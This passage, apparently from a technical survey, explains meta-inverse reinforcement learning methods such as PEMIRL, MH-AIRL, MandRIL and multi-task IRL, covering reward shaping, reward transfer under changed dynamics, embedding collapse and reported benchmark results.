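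When the reward is linear in the embedding z, the midpoint between two embeddings gives the average of their rewards. Whether that average makes sense depends on the features. If the rewards are negative squared distances to goals at −1 and +1, the average is −x² − 1, which is highest in the middle of the table. If each corner has its own feature, the average gives half the reward at both corners, which better represents a demonstrator who might want either. Returns are also linear in z for a fixed policy, and methods based on pretrained forward-backward features use this property.

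*Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody et al., 2026) compared linear and neural-network rewards on 3,186 voyages by 202 ships in the Canadian Arctic. The linear reward used 20 hand-chosen features, including ice, wind and the direction of the destination. A new agent trained on it reached the destination in at most 38.5% of episodes, and its success rate fell to 17.5% as it learned to loiter in high-reward waters. An agent trained on the neural-network reward succeeded in 59.1% of episodes. However, when a planner computed whole routes from each reward, the linear reward produced the most realistic routes, while those from the neural network were 12 to 14 times too long. The linear reward's features were fixed and both rewards were shared by all ships, so the comparison did not test φ(s)·z with a learned φ.

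They then gave the neural network an embedding z of each ship, inferred from three of its voyages. The success rate barely changed, at 59.2%, and the model predicted the ships' choices less well. The reward did depend on z, since changing z alone altered it 60% as much as changing the whole state and action. But z largely repeated known characteristics of the ship, such as those already in the state. A reward that responds strongly to z is therefore not enough evidence that z helps, though z could still help where goals really are hidden, as with the mug.

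### The blocked corridor

None of these designs prevents the network from learning a shaped reward. Consider a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with no discounting (γ = 1). The true reward is 1 for reaching C and 0 otherwise. Let the potential h be 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C, so that it increases with progress. A reward on states and actions that has absorbed this potential has the following values:

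| Move | True reward | Change in h | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right at B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The route through B earns 3 instead of 1. Every other route from A to C also earns 3, since shaping adds h(C) − h(A) = 2 to each.

Now a wall blocks the move from A to B, and the robot has to take a longer route that was already open. Moving right at A leaves the robot at A, but the learned reward is still 1 because it depends only on the state and the action. Ten blocked steps earn 10, while the longer route earns 3, so a policy trained on this reward would push against the wall until the episode ended.

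The solution that Fu and colleagues proposed is to write the shaping out explicitly. Yu and colleagues extended it with z:

f(s,s′,z) = r(s,z) + γh(s′,z) − h(s,z)

Here r and h are separate networks, and this f replaces the unrestricted one in the discriminator. A blocked step at A has s′ = A, so it earns h(A) − h(A) = 0. Ten blocked steps therefore still earn 0, while the longer route still earns 3. After training, h can also be discarded and a new policy trained on r alone. The potential h needs z as an input because progress towards the left corner is the opposite of progress towards the right one.

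Training can separate the two parts because f still has to match the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the maximum-entropy model, this is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the state's overall value V(s), which counts expected future reward and a bonus for randomness. With a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, the advantage is

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

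which has the same form as f. The network r does not receive the next state, so h has to account for the part that depends on it. The intended solution is for r to equal the true reward and h to equal V.

### When the reward is recoverable

Fu and colleagues proved that this solution is unique up to constants if the true reward and r depend only on the state (plus z, in the extended form) and the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable. Dynamics are decomposable when a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The proof also assumes that training reaches the optimum.

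The links matter because f determines the potential only through differences between possible next states. If the robot can go from s to either of two states, h must differ from V by the same amount in both, or the difference in f between the two moves would be wrong. When a chain of links connects all the states, h differs from V by the same amount everywhere. In the corridor, if the robot can stay put or move right, A leads to A or B, and B leads to B or C, so all three cells are linked.

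The condition fails on a checkerboard where the robot must move to an adjacent square at every step. Each move changes the colour of the robot's square, so no link connects the two colours. With γ = 1, the learned reward can add 5 on every white square and subtract 5 on every black one and still fit the expert's behaviour just as well, because the changes cancel along every route. On a new board where pushing against a wall leaves the robot in place, it can stay on a white square and collect an extra 5 per step. The state-only reward then fails in the same way as the state-action reward in the corridor.

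Random dynamics weaken the argument too. Behaviour then depends on the average potential over the possible next states, so errors in individual potentials can cancel. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes decomposable environments that still do not allow recovery of the reward up to a constant. It proposes a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This means there must not be two separate regions that the expert never leaves once inside.

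Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call this condition necessary and sufficient in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that large random transition matrices satisfy it with high probability, and attribute the poor transfer others had reported to the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training. But real transitions are far from random, since a mug can only slide to nearby positions, although they do extend their analysis to known obstacles. More seriously, the condition cannot be sufficient, because the checkerboard satisfies it whenever the expert can get from any square to any other, and its reward can still be wrong by an amount that depends on the square's colour.

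The prospects for transfer are worse when the reward can depend on more than the state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of demonstrator models, a learned reward may have the wrong optimal policies after a change in the dynamics, even if the change affects only one state. If the demonstrator model is invariant to potential shaping, transfer to a different discount factor isn't guaranteed either, because shaping terms computed with the old γ no longer cancel under the new one. Fu and colleagues avoid the first result by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

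An alternative to that assumption is to observe experts under different dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two experts can identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. However, it gives an example with two states and two actions in which the experts are only approximately optimal for the learned reward, and that reward leads to very poor behaviour in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers how to choose the dynamics for demonstrations so that as few demonstrations as possible are needed.

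More meta-training tasks therefore do not by themselves remove the ambiguity that shaping causes. If all tasks share the same dynamics, as Yu and colleagues assume, each z can have its own potential, so each additional task adds another undetermined potential.

### State-only or state-action rewards

A state-only reward cannot distinguish two actions taken in the same state, except through the states they lead to. It cannot penalize motor effort, or reward a gentle push more than a hard one if both leave the mug in the same place. A designer can sometimes fix this by adding the previous action or the mug's speed to the state. A state-action reward can express these preferences directly, but it can also encode the old dynamics, as in the corridor. Classifiers that take a demonstration and a state-action pair as input have the same risk.

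Fu and colleagues compared the two choices in 2017, on one task at a time and with the explicit shaping term. In one test, they moved the wall in a maze after learning the reward. In the other, they shrank and disabled two of the ant's front legs. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward, and the table gives each policy's average score on the true reward.

| Training signal | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
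|---|---|---|
| State-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| State-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Old imitation policy, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one, while the state-action reward led the agent back to the blocked path. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl on its hind legs but reached only about 41% of the score possible with the true reward. Yu and colleagues later found a similar pattern with the extended form in their tests under changed dynamics.

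Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the ordinary half-cheetah, Fu and colleagues' method scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, against 1811.2 for the expert. The standard half-cheetah reward penalizes large motor commands, which a state-only reward cannot represent, though this may not explain the whole gap. The losses were much smaller on the other three robots in that comparison.

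In a more recent comparison on Arctic shipping data, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained new agents on the state-only part of Fu and colleagues' form, without z. These agents reached their destinations in 80.9% of episodes, compared with 59.1% for agents trained on the neural-network reward without a shaping term. The rules of movement were the same as in training, so the gain came from a reward that was easier for new agents to learn from, not from robustness to new dynamics. Yu and colleagues' original implementation predicted the ships' choices better than either of these rewards, but agents trained on its reward succeeded in only 35% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs.

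## Training the encoder and the reward network together

The encoder can learn to infer tasks once the reward network is correct, and the reward network can learn to use z once the encoder's output is meaningful, but neither condition holds at the start of training. Yu and colleagues' method, Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning (PEMIRL), trains both networks at once. Several later methods extend PEMIRL or use it as a baseline.

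The training data are a single set of demonstrations, with no record of which ones share a goal. For the mug, the set might contain one push to each of a hundred goals, or fifty pushes to one goal and a few to others. PEMIRL is not told how common each goal is or how the mug responds to a push, and it cannot get more data from the expert. SMILe, by contrast, requires demonstrations grouped by task. Both methods need an environment in which to train the policy.

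### How the embedding collapses

Suppose half of the demonstrations push the mug left and half push it right. In the adversarial loop, the reward network, discriminator and policy all receive z, but the encoder's z is unrelated to the direction at first. The policy can then learn to push left or right equally often, whatever z is, while the reward network gives both corners the same reward. The policy's behaviour then matches the expert's for every value of z, so the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and training stops.

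Here z is unrelated to the direction and the reward ignores z, a state called embedding collapse. Changing only one network would not improve the fit, because a reward that used z would gain no information about the direction, and the current reward would still ignore a more informative z. At meta-test, the collapsed reward would rate the two corners equally after any demonstration.

Maximising the likelihood doesn't in general lead to a reward that ignores z, although *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* claims that it does. Yu and colleagues claim only that the plain adversarial method "could simply ignore" z. If the encoder separated the two directions, a reward that used z could give each demonstration's direction a probability close to 1 instead of one half, which is a much better fit. So collapse is a point where training can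 get stuck, rather than the best explanation of the data.

### The information term

PEMIRL counters collapse by maximising the mutual information between z and the trajectories that the reward favours. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(z;τ) = E[log p(z|τ) − log p(z)]

Here z comes from the prior over tasks, and τ comes from the maximum-entropy model with the reward f(s,a,z). In the collapsed case the mutual information is zero. If z had two equally likely values and could be determined from every trajectory, the mutual information would be log 2, or about 0.69.

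The posterior p(z|τ) is a problem, because computing it requires the partition function for every z. Yu and colleagues avoid this by adding two requirements. For each z, the trajectories under the learned reward should match the expert's. And the encoder's output q(z|τ) should match the posterior that the learned reward implies. They measure each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero only when two distributions are the same. With p_E for the expert's distribution and a weight of one on each requirement, the problem is to minimise

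−I(z;τ) + E[KL(p_E(τ|z) ‖ p(τ|z))] + E[KL(p(z|τ) ‖ q(z|τ))]

Written out, the mutual-information term and the encoder's mismatch add up to

E[log p(z) − log p(z|τ)] + E[log p(z|τ) − log q(z|τ)] = E[log p(z)] − E[log q(z|τ)]

The unknown posterior cancels. With a fixed prior, E[log p(z)] is a constant, so the problem becomes to maximise

−E[KL(p_E(τ|z) ‖ p(τ|z))] + L_info, where L_info = E[log q(z|τ)]

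The adversarial loop minimizes the remaining divergence, which amounts to the usual maximum-entropy fit for each z. L_info is high when the encoder assigns high probability to the z that produced a trajectory. Adding the prior's entropy, −E[log p(z)], to L_info gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is exact when the encoder outputs the true posterior.

With two equally likely values of z, the best L_info for a collapsed model is log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the bound is zero. If one value of z led to a left push 90% of the time and the other to a right push 90% of the time, the best encoder would raise L_info to 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, or about −0.33, and the bound to about 0.37.

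One weakness of this term is that mutual information does not distinguish the goal from other differences between demonstrations. If some demonstrators pushed quickly and others slowly, z could encode the speed, and L_info would be just as high. Yu and colleagues' experts differed mainly in their goals, so their experiments barely test this.

The other weakness comes from treating the prior as fixed. Yu and colleagues sample z by encoding a random demonstration rather than assuming a known prior, but this approximates the prior only once training has succeeded. Until then, the spread of z can change. For instance, halving every coordinate of z raises L_info by log 2 per coordinate without making z any more informative. The encoder's update treats the sampled z as fixed, so it doesn't directly push the encoder to shrink z, but a rise in L_info still doesn't prove that z has become more useful.

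### Teaching the reward network to use z

Updating the encoder to increase L_info is simple. The algorithm runs the policy with a known z and trains the encoder to predict that z from the resulting trajectory. This is ordinary supervised learning with z as the label.

The reward network is harder to update, because the reward does not appear in log q(z|τ). It affects L_info only by making some trajectories more likely than others. The recorded trajectories come from the policy, which has its own weights, so differentiating log q(z|τ) on these recordings with respect to the reward's weights θ would give zero. Yu and colleagues differentiate the maximum-entropy formula instead, which gives

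∂L_info/∂θ = E[log q(z|τ) · (G(τ,z) − E[G(τ′,z)])]

G(τ,z) is the gradient of the trajectory's total reward with respect to θ. The inner average is over other trajectories τ′ with the same z, and it comes from differentiating log Z. The update raises the reward of trajectories from which z is easier to infer than average and lowers the reward of those from which it is harder.

Suppose z is L or R with equal probability, and the policy pushes left 60% of the time under L and right 60% of the time under R. The best encoder gives L a probability of 0.6 after a left push and 0.4 after a right push. Given L, the gradient for the reward of a left push is 0.6 × 0.4 × (log 0.6 − log 0.4), or about 0.10. The reward therefore goes up, and the policy will push left more often under L. But if the policy pushed each way half the time under both values, the gradient would be zero. So L_info can strengthen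 a weak link between z and behaviour but cannot create one. Yu and colleagues start with an encoder that they have already trained by imitation, so from the first round z carries some information about the demonstrations.

The formula needs samples from the maximum-entropy distribution, but the algorithm only has samples from its policy. Yu and colleagues prove that the two distributions are the same, and the gradient estimate therefore unbiased, if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the current reward plus the bonus for randomness. In the published loop, however, the policy gets only one update per round while the reward keeps changing, so it lags behind the reward and the estimate has some bias. The proof doesn't give the size of this bias.

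### One round of training

A round of meta-training has seven steps:

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations from the pile.
2. Encode the first batch, drawing one z from q(z|τ) for each demonstration.
3. Run the policy π(a|s,z) with these values, keeping z fixed throughout each episode, and record the trajectories.
4. Update the encoder so that it gives a higher probability to the z behind each recorded trajectory.
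5. Update the reward network with the gradient of L_info.
6. Encode the second batch, and update the reward network again so that the discriminator separates the expert's steps from the policy's, given the z that belongs to each.
7. Improve the policy on the discriminator's score.

The rounds repeat until training converges. In step 7, Yu and colleagues use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

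The encoder is meant to interpret demonstrations, but step 4 trains it only on the policy's own trajectories, which early in training look very different from an expert's. The encoder could learn to infer z from the arm's erratic movements and then infer the wrong z from an expert's clean push. Starting from the imitation encoder should help here too. SMILe avoids the problem by training its encoder through the discriminator, which also processes the expert's steps.

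PEMIRL's demonstrations aren't grouped by task, so the z in step 6 always comes from the same demonstration as the steps paired with it. As a result, z could encode the path of one particular push, and the reward could then favour that path over the goal. A small z leaves less room for such details. SMILe can encode one demonstration and compare it with steps from another demonstration of the same task.

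In their implementation, Yu and colleagues also multiply L_info by 0.1, so matching the expert has ten times the relative weight it has in the derivation. They speed up the policy's training by adding a small imitation term. They train the discriminator on trajectories from the previous 20 rounds so that it doesn't overfit to the latest ones. The reward network has the shaping-aware form, with a reward r(s,z) and a separate potential.

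At meta-test time, the algorithm samples one z from the encoder's output for a single demonstration, without updating any weights. A robot can then run the existing policy π(a|s,z) or train a new policy on the reward for this z. Yu and colleagues tested both policies and scored them on the true reward.

### Results in the original environments

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated settings: the point in a maze, the ant, a robot arm sweeping an object to a goal, and an arm pushing a mug. Every setting except the ant had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. They compared PEMIRL with three other methods. Meta-IL infers z and trains a policy to copy the demonstration that z came from. Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator and an information term to this but does not aim to learn a reward. Plain adversarial IRL learns one reward and one policy from all the demonstrations, without z.

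The table gives the average return of each existing policy after one demonstration of a test task.

| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeping | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| Adversarial IRL, no z | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
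| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

Using z clearly helps, since the method without it comes last of the four on every task. But PEMIRL has little advantage over imitation that also uses z. Meta-IL does slightly better in the maze, and on the mug task the three methods that use z are within one point of each other, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 across five runs. PEMIRL has a clear lead only in sweeping. If a robot will always work in the environment where it trained, these results give little reason to infer a reward.

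The ant results provide less evidence about new tasks. The ant has only two directions to walk in, so a test demonstration is probably a new recording of a task that appeared in training.

### Results after the environment changed

The case for inferring a reward rests on tests with the maze with the moved barrier and a disabled ant like the one Fu and colleagues used. Yu and colleagues tested the existing policies in the changed environments without further training, and also trained new policies there on each learned reward.

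| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy, Meta-IL | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Existing policy, Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| Existing policy, PEMIRL | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy, adversarial IRL reward without z | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy, Meta-InfoGAIL discriminator | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| New policy, PEMIRL reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

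With PEMIRL's reward, the disabled ant learned to turn in the demonstrated direction and walk on its two healthy legs, reaching about 46% of the expert's score. Fu and colleagues' single-task reward led to a similar result, 41%, in a separate experiment. This suggests that sharing one reward network between tasks was not the main limitation.

Comparing −9.04 with −28.61 exaggerates the benefit of the reward, because Meta-IL's policy wasn't trained in the new maze. The new policies trained there on the two other learned signals still scored about −29, but neither signal depends on z. This second comparison therefore shows that the reward has to depend on the task, but it doesn't show that PEMIRL's way of training such a reward is better than another.

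Yu and colleagues ran these tests only on the maze and ant tasks. For the sweeping and mug tasks, they didn't train a new policy on the inferred rewards, so we know only that PEMIRL's policy works in the environment where it was trained.

### What the ablations show

Yu and colleagues also used the maze with the moved barrier for ablations, changing one part of the method at a time and training a new policy on the resulting reward.

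| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| z with 1 number | −10.58 |
| z with 3 numbers | −14.13 |
| z with 5 numbers | −15.41 |
| z with 3 numbers, without L_info | −39.24 |

Removing L_info has by far the largest effect, but it's less clear that collapse is the cause. If the reward had merely ignored z, we would expect a return close to the −29.07 of adversarial IRL, which has no z, but the return was much worse, at −39.24. L_info is also the encoder's only training signal in the published loop, so removing it may have frozen the encoder. Yu and colleagues don't report how much the failed reward depended on z, so the ablation shows that PEMIRL needs L_info but not what goes wrong without it.

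The size of z matters less. Yu and colleagues put the true number of dimensions at three and conclude that PEMIRL is robust to a wrong choice, since every size beat the best imitation policy. But the smallest z, which has one dimension, did best, by more than the spread between runs. One number describes a position on a plane poorly, so the goals may have varied mainly in one direction, or a rough estimate of the goal may have been enough.

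These figures do not match the main results. The standard version scores −14.13 here and −9.04 in the earlier comparison, supposedly in the same environment. The standard deviations are only 1.21 and 1.09, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper does not explain it. Comparisons within each table are therefore safer than comparisons between tables. The comparison with adversarial IRL above is between tables, but the gap there is larger than this five-point discrepancy.

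Yu and colleagues also tested PEMIRL with random dynamics, which break an assumption behind the reward gradient. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to each movement in a 60 by 100 cm maze. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL scored −30.58. PEMIRL evidently tolerates a little noise, but a mug that sometimes tips over or slips out of reach would be a harder test.

### The cost of training and of each new task

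Meta-training in the maze took about two hours on one GPU. It used about 32 million simulation steps, compared with 28 million for Meta-InfoGAIL. Meta-training for the ant used fewer steps, about 13.8 million, but took around 40 hours because the ant's states and actions have many more dimensions.

The slowest part of adapting to each new task is training a policy on the inferred reward. This took 5.4 million steps in the maze with the moved barrier and 18 million on the disabled ant. Training on the true reward took 4 million and 15 million steps, so reinforcement learning would need most of these steps even with a perfect reward. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need 75 hours for 5.4 million steps, not counting the time to reset each episode.

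Meta-training makes most sense when many new tasks will follow. For a single target task, it can require more training than a fixed budget allows. *Generalize and Guide* attributes the 11.0% average success rate of its PEMIRL baseline to this requirement.

### Adding skills to the task embedding

Many tasks have stages, and a single z has to describe every stage. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (MH-AIRL) adds a skill code that can change at every step. A high-level policy chooses the next skill code from the state, the previous code and z, and a low-level policy then chooses the action. In a kitchen, z might stand for "microwave, then kettle", while the skill codes stand for reaching, grasping and turning. Different tasks can share these skills, so a demonstration of one task can help with another.

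The demonstrations have no task or skill labels, so MH-AIRL uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first uses its current encoders to infer z and the skill codes for each demonstration. It then treats these guesses as labels and updates the reward, the policy and the encoders. One information term links z to the whole trajectory, as in PEMIRL. Another uses directed information, which measures how well the trajectory up to a given step reveals the current skill.

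Both terms act on the policy, not the reward network. The policy gets a bonus for trajectories from which z and the skill codes can be inferred, so MH-AIRL avoids PEMIRL's complicated reward gradient. But neither term directly trains the reward network to use z. The network learns to use z only because it is trained to distinguish expert trajectories from the policy's.

Each test task had stages. The half-cheetah had to reach half its target speed, slow to a stop and then reach the full target speed. The walker had a similar sequence, with varying body mass. The ant had to pass through a corner on the way to its goal, and a robot arm had to complete four kitchen jobs in a set order. The table gives average returns for MH-AIRL and two reduced versions.

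| Method | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 376.55 | 399.95 | 1593.17 | 400.00 |
| MH-AIRL | 292.79 | 357.59 | 1530.82 | 352.59 |
| With an imitation discriminator | 211.32 | 268.92 | 1064.78 | 212.13 |
| Without z | 126.85 | 225.48 | 533.80 | 83.97 |

Removing z hurts most in the kitchen, where the policy then has no way to determine which order to follow. The version without z also drops the information term for z, so the result doesn't show how much that term contributes on its own. MH-AIRL outperformed PEMIRL and SMILe on all four tasks, especially on the ant and in the kitchen. But the tasks favour a method with skills, because the right behaviour depends on the stage of the task. MH-AIRL's reward also depends on the previous and current skill codes, which can indicate the stage.

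These results are limited evidence about few-shot reward inference, because MH-AIRL received the true task variable z at test time instead of a demonstration. They measure how well the policy uses a correct z, not how well the encoder infers one. The main experiments also score the jointly trained policy and never train a new one on the learned reward. They transfer only the low-level skills, which helped a point agent learn faster in two unfamiliar mazes with an ordinary sparse reward.

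MH-AIRL is also harder to train. It has five networks, and careful tuning led to a 1:3:10 ratio of updates for the discriminator, the policy and the encoders. The same settings then worked in all of the paper's tests.

### Inferring the rewards of large populations

A taxi driver's best action depends on where the other taxis are. Modelling every pair of drivers is impractical, so a mean-field game has each agent respond to the population's distribution, called the mean field μ. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* extends PEMIRL to such games with a reward r(s,a,μ,z), where z might describe a driver's preferences.

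The population can behave differently for each z, so the algorithm must estimate a separate mean field for each z. It counts the demonstrations in each state at a given time, weighting each one by q(z|τ). If the encoder assigns a 90% probability to a driver preferring long trips, that driver adds 0.9 to the count for the long-trip population. As printed, the formula adds up to the overall probability of z rather than one, so the result still has to be divided by that probability.

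This estimate gives the encoder a second training signal. Changing the encoder changes the estimated populations, and therefore how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The algorithm includes this effect in the encoder's gradient, whereas PEMIRL's loop trains the encoder on L_info alone.

The method came close to the expert's policy and return in three simulated games, about virus infection, the spread of malware and investment in product quality. Each game had only two values of z. The two baselines learned one reward for everyone, so they could not have succeeded when the demonstrations mixed two rewards. The experiments did not include a comparison with PEMIRL or with a version of the method without the information term.

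A further experiment used a month of taxi records from part of Queens in New York, divided into a 10 by 10 grid, again with two values of z. Depending on the upper limit for prices, the learned policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3% to 3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents per ride, compared with the best policy under an existing model that has no driver types, while the number of passengers fell by 0.4% to 0.7%. But the profit calculation included driver types, which favours a policy trained with them. The drivers' real preferences are unknown, so there was no way to check whether the inferred rewards were correct.

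## Adapting reward weights instead of inferring an embedding

An algorithm can give each task its own reward weights θ, rather than an embedding z as PEMIRL does, and store what the tasks share as a prior over those weights or a starting point for them. In the mug example, the algorithm would start from weights that suit pushing tasks in general, then run IRL on the new demonstration until the reward favoured the left corner. The idea comes from multi-task IRL, which infers the rewards of several tasks together and is older than the task embeddings described so far.

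### Clustering demonstrations by intention

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) clustered unlabelled trajectories from people with different aims. They fixed the maximum number of clusters in advance and gave each cluster its own linear reward. Their algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster and refitting each cluster's reward by IRL, with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities.

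Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new demonstration belongs to each cluster, as in the earlier table with three tasks, so the cluster number serves as z. The policy maximises the average of the clusters' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. If a walk across a grid is equally likely to come from someone who avoids puddles and someone who ignores them, the averaged reward penalises puddles half as much as the first person's reward does.

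In a highway simulator, a human driver acted out four driving styles, including a "student" who avoids collisions but does not mind leaving the road. Given a new drive by the student, the clustering method earned more reward than both a learner that used only that drive and one that pooled all the drives as if they shared one reward.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed the need to choose the number of clusters. After M trajectories, a new one joins an existing cluster of n trajectories with prior probability n/(M + c), or starts a new cluster with its own reward with probability c/(M + c), where the designer sets the constant c. With 99 earlier trajectories and c = 1, a new reward has a prior probability of 1%.

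They tested this on another highway problem with three different drivers. For a new trajectory, the learned policy's value was about 0.3 below the best possible on average, compared with 0.41 for IRL on that trajectory alone. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method fell short by 0.82 with up to six clusters and by 4.14 with up to three, the true number. With the limit of three, it found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often merged drivers with different aims. Bad clustering can therefore be much worse than ignoring the other tasks. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) later proposed starting the alternation from a clustering of the demonstrations' features.

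Gleave and Habryka (2018) object in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that clustering reduces the problem to several single-task ones and does not exploit similarities between their rewards. Even if we correctly clustered a hundred demonstrators who pushed the mug to a hundred different goals, we would learn almost nothing about the next goal.

### A shared prior or baseline

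Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, modelled the similarities between tasks directly. Each task has its own reward, drawn from a distribution that all tasks share, and the algorithm infers this distribution together with the rewards. In one test they divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks, and their method's advantage over plain imitation grew with the number of tasks. In another, with one 50-step demonstration per task, their model improved as they added tasks, while a model with a single reward for all tasks slowly got worse.

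Their algorithm is computationally difficult. Its simplest version draws rewards for all tasks at random and weights each draw by how well it explains all the demonstrations, but very few draws explain them all. Gleave and Habryka call the inference intractable even for moderately sized finite-state environments.

*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) replaces the distribution with one baseline reward, which represents the demonstrator's standing preferences. Each task's reward must fit its own demonstrations while staying close to the baseline. Li and Burdick tested this on simulated hilly terrain, where the penalty for crossing each patch was the same in every task and only the goal moved. Sharing the baseline made the learned rewards correlate better with the true ones.

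Of the distances compared, the Huber loss did best on average, and one based on entropy did very badly. The Huber loss grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones. It therefore penalizes a large change at one state, such as the goal, less than a squared loss would, which would explain why it did well here.

### Pulling each task towards the average

Gleave and Habryka added a similar penalty to maximum causal entropy IRL. For each task i, their algorithm maximises

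log P(demonstrations of task i | θᵢ) − (λ/2)‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the current average of all the tasks' weights. The penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄, and a larger λ makes the prior narrower. It adds only one simple term to the gradient, so it costs little more than ordinary IRL.

The test used a 9 by 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver cells, with some walls. One task rewarded silver, another gold, and a third both. The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories for each of two tasks and between one and 100 for the remaining task. With two trajectories, all five runs produced a near-optimal policy. A single trajectory was enough only in the best run, so the "one-shot" result in the abstract is the best case. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 trajectories even in its best run.

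Pooling the demonstrations worked when the target task rewarded both metals, but never earned a positive return on the other two tasks. The regularised method also failed on those two when it had no demonstration of the target task. The average reward was therefore not good enough on its own, and one or two target trajectories added a lot of information.

However, all three tasks used the same map, and the algorithm learned a separate reward for each cell instead of a value for gold or lava. The other tasks could show that a particular cell was worth avoiding, but this knowledge would be useless if the lava moved. The strength of the prior, λ, also mattered when there were very few trajectories. A value of 0.1 was then more reliable than 0.01 or 1, the other two values tested, though all three did well with 20 trajectories.

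Penalising distances between weights makes less sense for neural networks, because a small change to some weights can alter the reward much more than a large change to others. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried to learn starting weights for the reward network with a method called Reptile. It runs a few steps of adversarial IRL on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats this with other tasks.

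The experiments tested Reptile, with adversarial IRL as the inner algorithm, on a simulated car in a valley with the goal flag on one hill and a decoy on the other. When the goal was always on the same side in each task, ordinary adversarial IRL already learned a near-optimal policy from a handful of trajectories, leaving little room for improvement. When the side changed at random between episodes and the flag's colour marked the goal, adversarial IRL failed to find a good solution reliably even with 100 trajectories, so Reptile had no good solutions to move towards. New policies trained on the learned rewards also failed in most runs, even where the original policy did well. These failures are evidence against using adversarial IRL as the inner algorithm, but only weak evidence about whether a learned starting point can help.

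### MandRIL's starting point

Meta Reward and Intention Learning (MandRIL), by Xu and colleagues, avoids the adversarial loop by computing the maximum-entropy gradient directly. It chooses starting weights based on how good the reward is after adaptation. MandRIL extends model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method for finding weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses MAML to personalise reward models for language models. It treats each user as a task and uses a little feedback instead of demonstrations.

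Suppose the reward has one weight θ, and the loss on a new task is (θ − 4)², so the gradient is 2(θ − 4). With a step size of 0.25, one step from θ = 3 reaches 3.5, where the loss is 0.25. One step from θ = 0 reaches 2, where the loss is 4. The starting point therefore makes a big difference when the algorithm can take only one step.

The starting point with the lowest average loss can be worse for adaptation than another. Suppose task A has the loss 2(θ − 4)² and task B has the loss θ². The sum of the losses is lowest at θ = 2.67. One step from there takes task A to its optimum of 4, but task B only reaches 1.33, where its loss is still 1.78. From θ = 0, one step also takes task A to 4, and task B is already at its optimum. Ordinary pre-training would therefore give θ = 2.67, while MAML would give θ = 0 because it minimizes the losses after the step.

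A round of meta-training in MandRIL runs as follows:

1. Sample several tasks and divide each task's demonstrations into an adaptation set and a held-out set.
2. Compute the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward and how often it would visit each state and take each action there.
3. Adapt the weights to each task with an inner step, θ′ = θ − α∇L_adapt(θ). L_adapt is the maximum-entropy IRL loss on the adaptation set and α is the step size.
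4. Repeat the calculation in step 2 for the adapted reward and measure its IRL loss on the held-out demonstrations.
5. Change θ to reduce the sum of these held-out losses over the tasks.

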